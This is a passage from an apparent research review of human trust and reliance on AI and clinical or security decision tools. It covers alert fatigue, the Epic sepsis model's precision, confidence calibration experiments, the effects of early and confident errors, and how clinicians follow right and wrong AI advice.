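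Clinicians can be right to dismiss an alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists legitimate reasons, including duplicate messages and exceptions the clinician already knows about. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. A doctor who has considered and rejected a warning may have good reason to reject it again. A high dismissal rate therefore shows low compliance, but it shows under-reliance only if the dismissed alerts were correct.

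Complaints are also an unreliable measure. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that tracked only complaints might think its alerts had improved when staff were ignoring them completely.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in 7% of them.

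The model generated alerts for 18% of the hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. Many of the correct alerts would have given them little new information. Only 183 of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

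Epic had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened. A model trained that way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised.

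In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions at four health systems, using cut-offs that detected 60% of sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston.

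| Setting | Version | Hospital encounters | Sepsis cases detected | Precision per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 38,455 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | First | 227,091 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Second, tuned | 227,091 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Boston area, 2024 | Second, untuned | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison, because the Michigan study defined sepsis differently. The second version roughly doubled precision, but at least three in four flagged patients still did not develop sepsis. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first.

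Clinicians would also see false alarms more often than precision per encounter suggests, because the model can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed individual predictions over the next eight hours, precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

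Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but note that it reduces the number of alerts and can't make them more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting alerts for eight hours reduced the model's ability to rank patients by risk from an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert can mute a correct one just before sepsis begins.

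These studies measured the model's alerts but not how clinicians responded, so they show conditions likely to cause alert fatigue, not the fatigue itself. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) describes a study of a different sepsis system, covering 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, which suggests that timely responses might reduce deaths. However, the study did not randomise clinicians' responses, so other differences in care could explain some of the gap.

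*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors and found that staff sometimes ignored the alarms or switched them off. The alerts' effects were mostly negative in 30 of the studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4.

### Reconciling disregard with over-reliance

Both patterns could come from the same process. While a tool's errors are rare or unseen, frequent confident alerts give people little reason to check, so they accept more of them. Once people learn that many of the alerts are false, they start to ignore them.

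Experiments support the second half well. In a study by Bliss and colleagues, students responded less often when fewer alarms were true. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants treated red and amber alerts very differently after practising with feedback. The city-photograph experiments by Li and colleagues fit both halves. An overconfident AI led people to make more errors, and a separate group who knew it was overconfident adopted fewer of its answers.

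There is less evidence that frequency matters by itself. Two groups in Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's experiment come close to testing this. Red cues were right 90% of the time in both groups, but the published settings imply that they appeared before about 38% of the images in one group and 53% in the other. Compliance did not differ measurably. However, the comparison included only 30 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The green cues were also more accurate in the group that saw more red ones. *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* also varied how often red cues appeared, but its abstract reports differences by validity and none by frequency.

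The claim that errors persist because they are unseen is an inference, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. With the sensitive detector, an analyst who opens ten alerts will find that eight or nine are false. With the strict detector, 30 attacks are among the roughly 9,880 events that raised no alert. An analyst who checked 100 of these events at random would have a 74% chance of finding no attacks. People can therefore discover a tool's false alarms within an hour and remain unaware of its wrong dismissals for months.

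Effort may explain this pattern instead. Accepting a recommendation to dismiss an alert saves work, while acting on an alarm creates it, so a busy analyst might accept dismissals and ignore alarms without having learned anything about precision. Laboratory evidence partly contradicts this, since people checked 92% of two-state alarms when they could. But those checks took seconds, and investigating a security alert can take much longer.

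An experiment could separate the two explanations by making confident dismissals and confident alarms wrong equally often, then showing analysts both kinds of error. Analysts should become warier of both dismissals and alarms if learning drives the response, but keep accepting the dismissals if effort drives it.

Users may also start to disregard some of a tool's alerts while still accepting others. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports that analysts facing a steady stream of low-value alerts suppress whole categories and skim by severity, but also rely too heavily on the tool's severity scores. Someone who ignores most alerts depends more on the label used to select the rest. Similarly, when Wiczorek and Manzey's participants couldn't check the alerts, they acted on 99% of red alarms but 31% of amber warnings within the same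 15 minutes.

None of these experiments followed the same people to see whether they went from accepting high-confidence alerts to ignoring them as false ones accumulated. The closest field evidence is Ancker and colleagues' study of six new reminders, which found no general decline in acceptance. But those reminders carried no confidence labels, and clinicians already received thousands of others each year, so many may have made up their minds about reminders before the new ones were introduced.

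## Early errors and confident mistakes

Someone using a new tool has to guess how reliable its "high confidence" label is. By the fiftieth case they may know, if they have found out which of the labelled outputs were right. The same label can therefore affect a person differently on the fifth case and the fiftieth. Many of the experiments on wording and confidence displays ended before the fiftieth case or never told participants the correct answers.

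### Learning what a confidence figure is worth

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, followed this learning over 50 trials. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI had judged to have the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the groups saw different confidence figures.

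| AI's confidence figures | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low confidence meant a right answer) | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones, so they had become better at telling them apart. In the city-photograph experiments, however, people who knew that the AI was overconfident became sceptical of all its answers. Fifty rounds of feedback may teach people to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when a warning and ten practice photographs cannot. But Li and Steyvers also made the task easy to learn. Their figures separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that an ideal observer would have scored 97%, and few real tools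 come close to that.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = τ + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here τ is the user's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. When that confidence is 50%, the log-odds are zero, so only τ matters. Participants first treated "50%" as about a 65% chance of being right. The fitted values imply that by the last trial they treated it as about 13% if the AI was overconfident and 92% if it was underconfident.

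After each answer, the model adjusts the user's trust, τ, in proportion to their surprise. If the user expects an answer to be right with 90% probability, their surprise is 0.1 when it is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. Even if people learned equally fast from successes and errors, one confident error would therefore change their trust nine times as much as one confident success.

Apparently, people can learn to discount a confidence figure that is always too high, but many don't learn to treat high confidence as a bad sign. In the group whose confidence figures were reversed, 44% of people were still scoring 60% or less in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

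### Confident errors in a betting game

A tool can also perform well for a while and then make several confident mistakes in a row. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simulated question-answering system in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

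On ordinary items, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so any answer to these items with confidence above 55% was right. The control group saw only ordinary items. Another group saw ten ordinary items, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary items.

The five confident errors lowered the mean bet from 7 cents to 5 and the share of correct judgements from 89% to 78%, compared with the control group. Bets also fell, but by less, in a third group that saw five right answers with confidence of only 10% to 40%. After the disruption, the control group won 5.2 cents per item, the group with underconfident right answers 4.2, and the group with confident errors 4.0.

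In the study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people bet on their own verdict, which could be that the AI was wrong. The bet shows how well they thought they could read the confidence figure, so the researchers are not quite right to treat it as a measure of trust in the AI.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Mean bet, to item 40 | Correct judgements, to item 40 | Mean bet, after item 40 | Correct judgements, after item 40 | Winnings per item |
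|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Bets were lower with three errors and lower still with five, then levelled off. Judgement partly recovered, most visibly after nine errors, but bets barely changed over the last 20 items.

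Some of that recovery may be an artefact. The table's caption doesn't make clear whether the figures up to item 40 include the misleading items. If they do, a person who fell for all nine would lose about 22 points in that column without getting any worse at judging ordinary items. The table also gives 86% and then 90% for the group with five errors, while the main comparison gives 78%. The lasting damage to judgement is therefore uncertain, but the drop in bets appears both times.

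The smaller bets reduced participants' winnings. Wins and losses were symmetrical, so anyone who expected to be right more often than not would have earned most by betting 10 cents every time. After item 40, the group with five errors judged almost as well as the control group but staked 1.5 cents less. By a rough calculation, the smaller stakes account for about four-fifths of the difference in winnings. Still, some caution was reasonable, since participants could not know that the confident errors were over.

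Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put confident errors in only one of them, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Analysts who see a security tool make confident errors about suspicious files might therefore rely less on its advice about logins, even if that advice is excellent. Exaggerated confidence helped participants in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, but it could similarly reduce trust once users learn the correct answers.

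### Early errors and late ones

Dhuliawala and colleagues always placed the errors after item 10. Researchers who moved an error around have reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to review 14 images with an AI classifier. Participants acted as either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. The classifier made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which was mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

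Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In pairwise comparisons, only the military groups differed significantly. But context had no significant effect in the overall analysis, alone or in combination with timing or severity, and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people, so it is too early to conclude that late, severe errors do less harm in social media moderation.

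The larger problem is that everyone rated their trust only once, after the fourteenth image. People who saw the error first had 13 correct classifications after it, while people who saw it last had none. The result could mean that recent errors weigh more in memory, or only that trust had no time to recover when the error came last.

Studies that measured reliance as well as trust, or tracked reliance after the error, mostly find early errors more damaging. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. In the two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a substantial early error reduced reliance persistently, while a late one reduced it less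 and only temporarily. Timing did not matter when users had more control over how they used the predictions.

Early errors thus seem to have the most effect on what people do later, and recent errors on how they rate a tool right afterwards. Arithmetic explains part of this. If users keep a running average of how often a tool is right, a first error on the second case cuts the average from 100% to 50%, while a first error on the twelfth cuts it only to 92%. But after twelve cases with one error, the average is 92% whether the error came early or late. An early error can therefore do lasting harm only if it also changes how people treat the evidence that follows.

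Research on first impressions suggests that this happens to people who can recognise the errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 photographs of insects and related animals to novices and to people with at least a year of university courses in entomology. A simulated classifier named each animal and highlighted the parts that supported its answer. It was right on 19 photographs and wrong on 21. Half of each group saw all the right answers first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. The 111 participants whose data the researchers kept rated their trust after every five photographs.

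Experienced participants who saw the right answers first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and raised it only slightly, even though the classifier ended with 19 right answers in a row. One of them noticed that the classifier had become much better but by then considered its earlier mistakes "too scandalous". Of the 27 people in the errors-first group, only 8 described an increase in trust, and 11 expressed strong distrust throughout.

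Nourani and colleagues found no such effect among novices, who trusted the classifier too much in either order. Participants received no feedback on the answers, so the experienced ones had to use their own knowledge to spot mistakes. Most novices presumably couldn't do this, so both orders would have looked much the same to them. The experiment measured trust, not reliance. Some lasting suspicion was also justified, because the classifier failed more than half the time.

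### When the answers come late or never

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people get no feedback. Students first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. In the main conditions, they then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a 2025 language model. The researchers instructed it to argue for the right answer in all of the first four discussions or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth discussion of the third experiment, the model always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of.

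| Model's record in the first four discussions | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times. This agrees with the city-photograph experiments, where people without feedback did no better than chance at recognising a miscalibrated AI.

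Feedback can also leave users more exposed to a tool's next confident mistake when it has taught them that the tool's confidence is reliable. When the model was wrong on the fifth question, students who had seen it get the first four right gave up a correct answer more often than students who had never learned the results. The first four results had given them good reason to trust it.

People may also suspect a problem without acting on it. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the final question, which they felt unsure about, the two models persuaded them about equally often (89% and 90%).

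Jones and colleagues note that feedback outside the laboratory can be late, confounded with other causes, or absent. In medicine, a biopsy result may take days, and doctors don't usually biopsy a mole that looks harmless. If a patient stays well after a sepsis alert and early antibiotics, staff may never know whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

In security triage, analysts can also misjudge a label's accuracy because they don't see all the wrong dismissals. Suppose a tool dismisses 1,000 alerts with high confidence and is wrong about 20 of them. The analyst accepts every dismissal, and one in ten of the missed attacks comes to light within the month. The analyst learns of two errors, so a label that is right 98% of the time appears to be right 99.8% of the time. Errors among low-confidence recommendations are much easier to find if the analyst investigates those. Experience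 will therefore make the "high" label look better than it is, and more practice will not correct the impression.

Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people had little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. Relying on agreement is sensible if the user's confidence is justified, but otherwise a tool that makes the same mistakes as its user will look reliable because of them.

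None of these experiments delayed feedback by days or gave it on only a small share of cases. It is unclear how much people would still learn under those conditions, which are closer to hospital and security work.

### Whether users become locked in

Malamas and Koutras described participants who began relying on the tool or resisting it early on and mostly continued to do so. If these habits were fixed, users would keep them even after seeing clear evidence that the tool had changed.

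Most of the evidence is against this. More than 85% of Li and Steyvers' participants learned to interpret an overconfident or underconfident AI, and reliance recovered in the legal cases. The December 2025 doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that some first experiences can anchor behaviour, but describes the resulting over-reliance or under-reliance as temporary.

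A weaker claim, that people adjust slowly and incompletely, fits better because it would cover both the experienced entomologists and the bettors whose stakes stayed low for 45 items. When Dhuliawala and colleagues tried to predict each bet, the person's average previous bet was a more important predictor than the AI's current confidence. This could reflect path dependence, but it could equally mean that some people bet more than others throughout.

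In a logistics field experiment reported in *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that workers relied less on an algorithm after it malfunctioned, and that their reliance did not fully recover once it worked normally again. But the failure also prompted those who had relied on it most to put more effort into evaluating and improving its recommendations, and seems to have reduced their over-reliance.

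Reliance may be harder to escape than resistance in security triage, because it produces less evidence that could correct it. An analyst who distrusts a recommendation to dismiss an alert investigates it, which takes extra work but often shows that the tool was right. If the analyst trusts the recommendation and closes the alert, they usually don't learn whether it was right. Colleagues could reinforce this reliance. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation of users who learn from one another. Seeing what peers did made the simulated users check less, and the design of feedback determined whether the group slid into unverified reliance. The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens among real users.

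### What has restored trust

A run of correct outputs is the most dependable remedy so far for trust lost after an error. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people saw a language model answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. Each participant also saw confidence scores, read an explanation of the system's capabilities, or gave feedback, and recovery did not differ among the three groups. No group went without a remedy, so the study can't show whether any of the three was better than nothing. Some participants still expressed distrust at the end.

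Getting users more involved has mixed results. In *When Algorithms Err*, giving users control over how to use the predictions removed the effect of timing. But according to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), people who corrected a system on tasks with a definite answer came to trust it less, whether or not its accuracy improved in response. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) hoped a debugging exercise would teach 234 people when to rely on an AI, but the participants relied on it less, possibly because the exercise exposed the AI's weaknesses early.

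Restored trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves it. According to the thesis on trust dynamics, recovery may not always be appropriate. Some researchers therefore propose interfaces that can raise or lower trust depending on the user's current level, as in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). An analyst judging a repaired tool by its results alone would have to check about 59 outputs in a row, and find them all correct, to be 95% sure that it errs less than once in 20 cases, but participants in the legal experiment regained their trust within 14 cases.

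## Whether the effects hold for trained professionals

Most participants in the experiments on wording and confidence were members of the public, recruited online and often given tasks they could not do alone. The most they could lose was a small bonus. A doctor, by contrast, has years of training, is responsible for the outcome, and may be short of time. A few of the earlier experiments involved professionals, such as loan specialists and the clinicians who followed instructions about crisis calls more than they followed flags.

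Much of this research has been done in medicine, and findings about doctors may not apply to lawyers, pilots or soldiers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 healthcare studies published since 2015. Only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports. Researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested its effects.

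### How the same cue could act differently

People often fall back on their own judgement when a tool hedges or shows a low confidence figure, so the effect depends on how good that judgement is. Suppose a tool hedges on recommendations that are right 60% of the time. If people then use their own judgement instead, the hedge could lower the accuracy of a novice who is right on half of those cases and raise that of a specialist who is right on 80%.

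Professionals also have different reasons for checking a recommendation or accepting it unchecked. Expertise makes them more likely to catch an error, while time pressure makes each check harder to justify. Accountability should encourage checking by making mistakes more serious for the person deciding, but it could discourage checking if a doctor expects less blame for following a tool than for overriding it.

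### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience to judge 24 images of skin marks. They rated each image on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

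The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right (10.0%, their relative AI reliance). They kept their first answer in 487 of the 569 cases where it was right and the AI was wrong (85.6%, their relative self-reliance). Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have given them 79%.

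The dermatologists' high self-reliance mostly reflects a reluctance to change their answers. On average, they moved their sliders about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position. They moved them slightly further when the advice was right than when it was wrong, but both averages round to the same figure.

The scoring also lowers the 10% figure. Küper and colleagues counted answers in the middle of the scale, from 41 to 60, as wrong. A dermatologist who began at 20 for a malignant mark and moved to 55 after seeing the AI's answer of 80 was therefore counted as not switching. One who moved from 65 to 58 after wrong advice was counted as abandoning a right answer.

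Cues that lower acceptance of AI advice could harm users like these dermatologists. The AI's advice led to 139 corrections and 82 new errors. If a hedge on every recommendation halved both, the dermatologists would make about 70 fewer corrections and 41 fewer errors, and their accuracy would fall by about half a point. The drop is small because they already relied so little on the AI.

The professionals were already missing a larger benefit from the AI's advice. If they had adopted its answer in a random half of the cases where either they or the AI, but not both, were right, their accuracy would have reached about 72%, even without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. However, the experiment did not vary wording or the form of the confidence display, so it shows the professionals' baseline but not how they would respond to a cue.

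### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Other clinicians have seemed much more suggestible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that highlights possible signs of autism in a child's notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two of them with the software. Their diagnoses were right 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

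| Who decided | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with little experience | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists with moderate experience | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Trainees judging autism cases | 68.8% | 0% |
| Trained clinicians judging autism cases | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| Dermatologists | 70.5% | 43.9% |

Experience seems to protect people against bad advice, but the autism figures are uncertain because the software's suggestion was wrong in only 10 decisions, four of them by trainees. The difference between trainees and trained clinicians was statistically significant (p = .031), but the overall drop from 62.5% to 40.0% was not. Accuracy was 57.1% with the software and 66.7% without it, also not a significant difference. Clinicians were about as confident after wrong suggestions as after right ones.

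A gap between the two columns can also overstate how far advice misled people, because the AI's errors may fall on harder cases. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were right on 67% of the images the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong. So about 16 of the 27 points between their final scores did not come from the advice.

The same problem affects the autism study. In one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion, only three of six clinicians answered correctly without the software, and two of six did with it. The researchers had also accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, which was the correct answer.

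In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) distinguished doctors being persuaded by an AI's mistakes from doctors making the same mistakes independently. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI, built on GPT-4o, produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

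More than a third of the doctors' diagnoses would therefore have matched the AI's errors anyway. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance, though it was not statistically significant (p = .09). Seeing the suggestions also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

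Differences in procedure may explain much of the contrast with the dermatologists, so the results don't show that radiologists are by nature more trusting than dermatologists. The dermatologists gave an answer before seeing the advice, which may have anchored them. The autism software showed its suggestion while clinicians were still reading the notes. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had also just seen 10 correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to trust the eleventh.

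### Explanations and stated confidence on chest X-rays

An experiment published in a radiology journal in 2024 varied explanations and confidence together. The participants were 220 American physicians, mostly still in training, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six.

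Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the areas of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. Others saw global explanations, which showed the X-ray beside a typical example of the same condition. The AI's stated confidence varied at random between 65% and 94%, so it did not indicate whether the advice was right.

| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Time on right advice |
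|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19 seconds |
| Global | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23 seconds |

Local explanations raised accuracy when the advice was right (p < .001). The small drop when it was wrong was not significant, but there were only 429 such readings, and a drop of 10 points is also compatible with the data. Across all readings, physicians were right 76% of the time with local explanations and 71% with global ones. An AI that was right on three-quarters of the cases would, by itself, have matched the physicians who saw local explanations.

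The timing suggests why local explanations had this effect. Physicians who saw them agreed with the advice more quickly, by about the same margin whether it was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. A box marking the exact spot on an X-ray should help a doctor check the advice, but it also seems to have made doctors more willing to accept it.

When the advice was right, local explanations helped physicians who were not radiologists only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes swayed the non-specialists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence comparisons with a typical case. They had also made the boxes more precise and the examples more typical at high confidence, so stated confidence alone may not have caused the difference.

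Neither the explanation nor the confidence figure measurably changed how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their diagnosis. The choice of display did affect their decisions, but asking them which display they preferred would not have revealed that effect.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-ray images. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased images equal weight, from 79.1% to 83.8%. The groups with and without explanations both detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. A general increase in caution or suspicion of disease would not easily explain this result, but it does not show how often the radiologists followed the AI's errors.

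*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) varied the stated source of the advice. Radiologists were more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. For physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who are less expert at reading X-rays, the difference was only 0.06.

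### Longer explanations from language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked alone. The other groups saw output from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

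| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The last column covers cases where both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the step-by-step format improved accuracy significantly over having no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors.

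Their figures give only weak support to that explanation. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step argument as with a single diagnosis, and they paid little attention to whether the explanation was right. Much of the advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step explanations.

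That comparison drops many informative cases, and the step-by-step format still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. More worrying, radiologists who received a list of possible diagnoses were the most likely to adopt a wrong first choice, even though doctors often write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

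*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and standard explanations did not prevent the decline.

### Asking doctors to judge the AI

If professionals know enough to catch errors, a reminder to look for them might be enough. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. They call the study a quasi-experiment, though a computer randomly assigned the participants. Twenty physicians in Japan read 20 patient histories, each with an AI's list of 10 possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. Half of the physicians also had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

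Asking physicians whether the list contained the right diagnosis did not help them. Those who answered the question diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that was not significant. They correctly answered yes for 87 of 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but correctly answered no for only 36 of 100 that did not. Overall, they answered yes about three-quarters of the time, although only half the lists contained the right diagnosis.

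Physicians' diagnoses were more accurate when they had judged the AI's list correctly (54.5%) than when they had not (20.8%). This doesn't show that better judgement of the AI leads to better diagnosis, because a doctor who recognises appendicitis can both find it on the list and write it down as the diagnosis.

Doctors in the exercise had to calibrate their trust without seeing a confidence figure, a record on similar cases, or the correct answers as they went along. Earlier experiments suggested that a question helps people who have the information to answer it, but here deciding whether the list was complete was nearly as hard as making the diagnosis. The study could also have missed a moderate benefit because it had only 10 doctors in each group.

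### Experience, thinking style and workload

Advice, whether good or bad, often affects less experienced professionals the most. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased output sharply reduced the gains. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians, senior doctors checked the AI's output more actively than junior ones. Clinicians became more confident with the tool, but not significantly more accurate.

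Experience with a particular tool may matter as much as experience in medicine. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists who had used AI for chest X-rays daily for about four years. Some had learned which findings it tended to get wrong and rechecked those. One thought newly graduated doctors were more likely to accept its output without question. These are opinions, but a half-hour experiment is too short for participants to learn which errors a tool tends to make.

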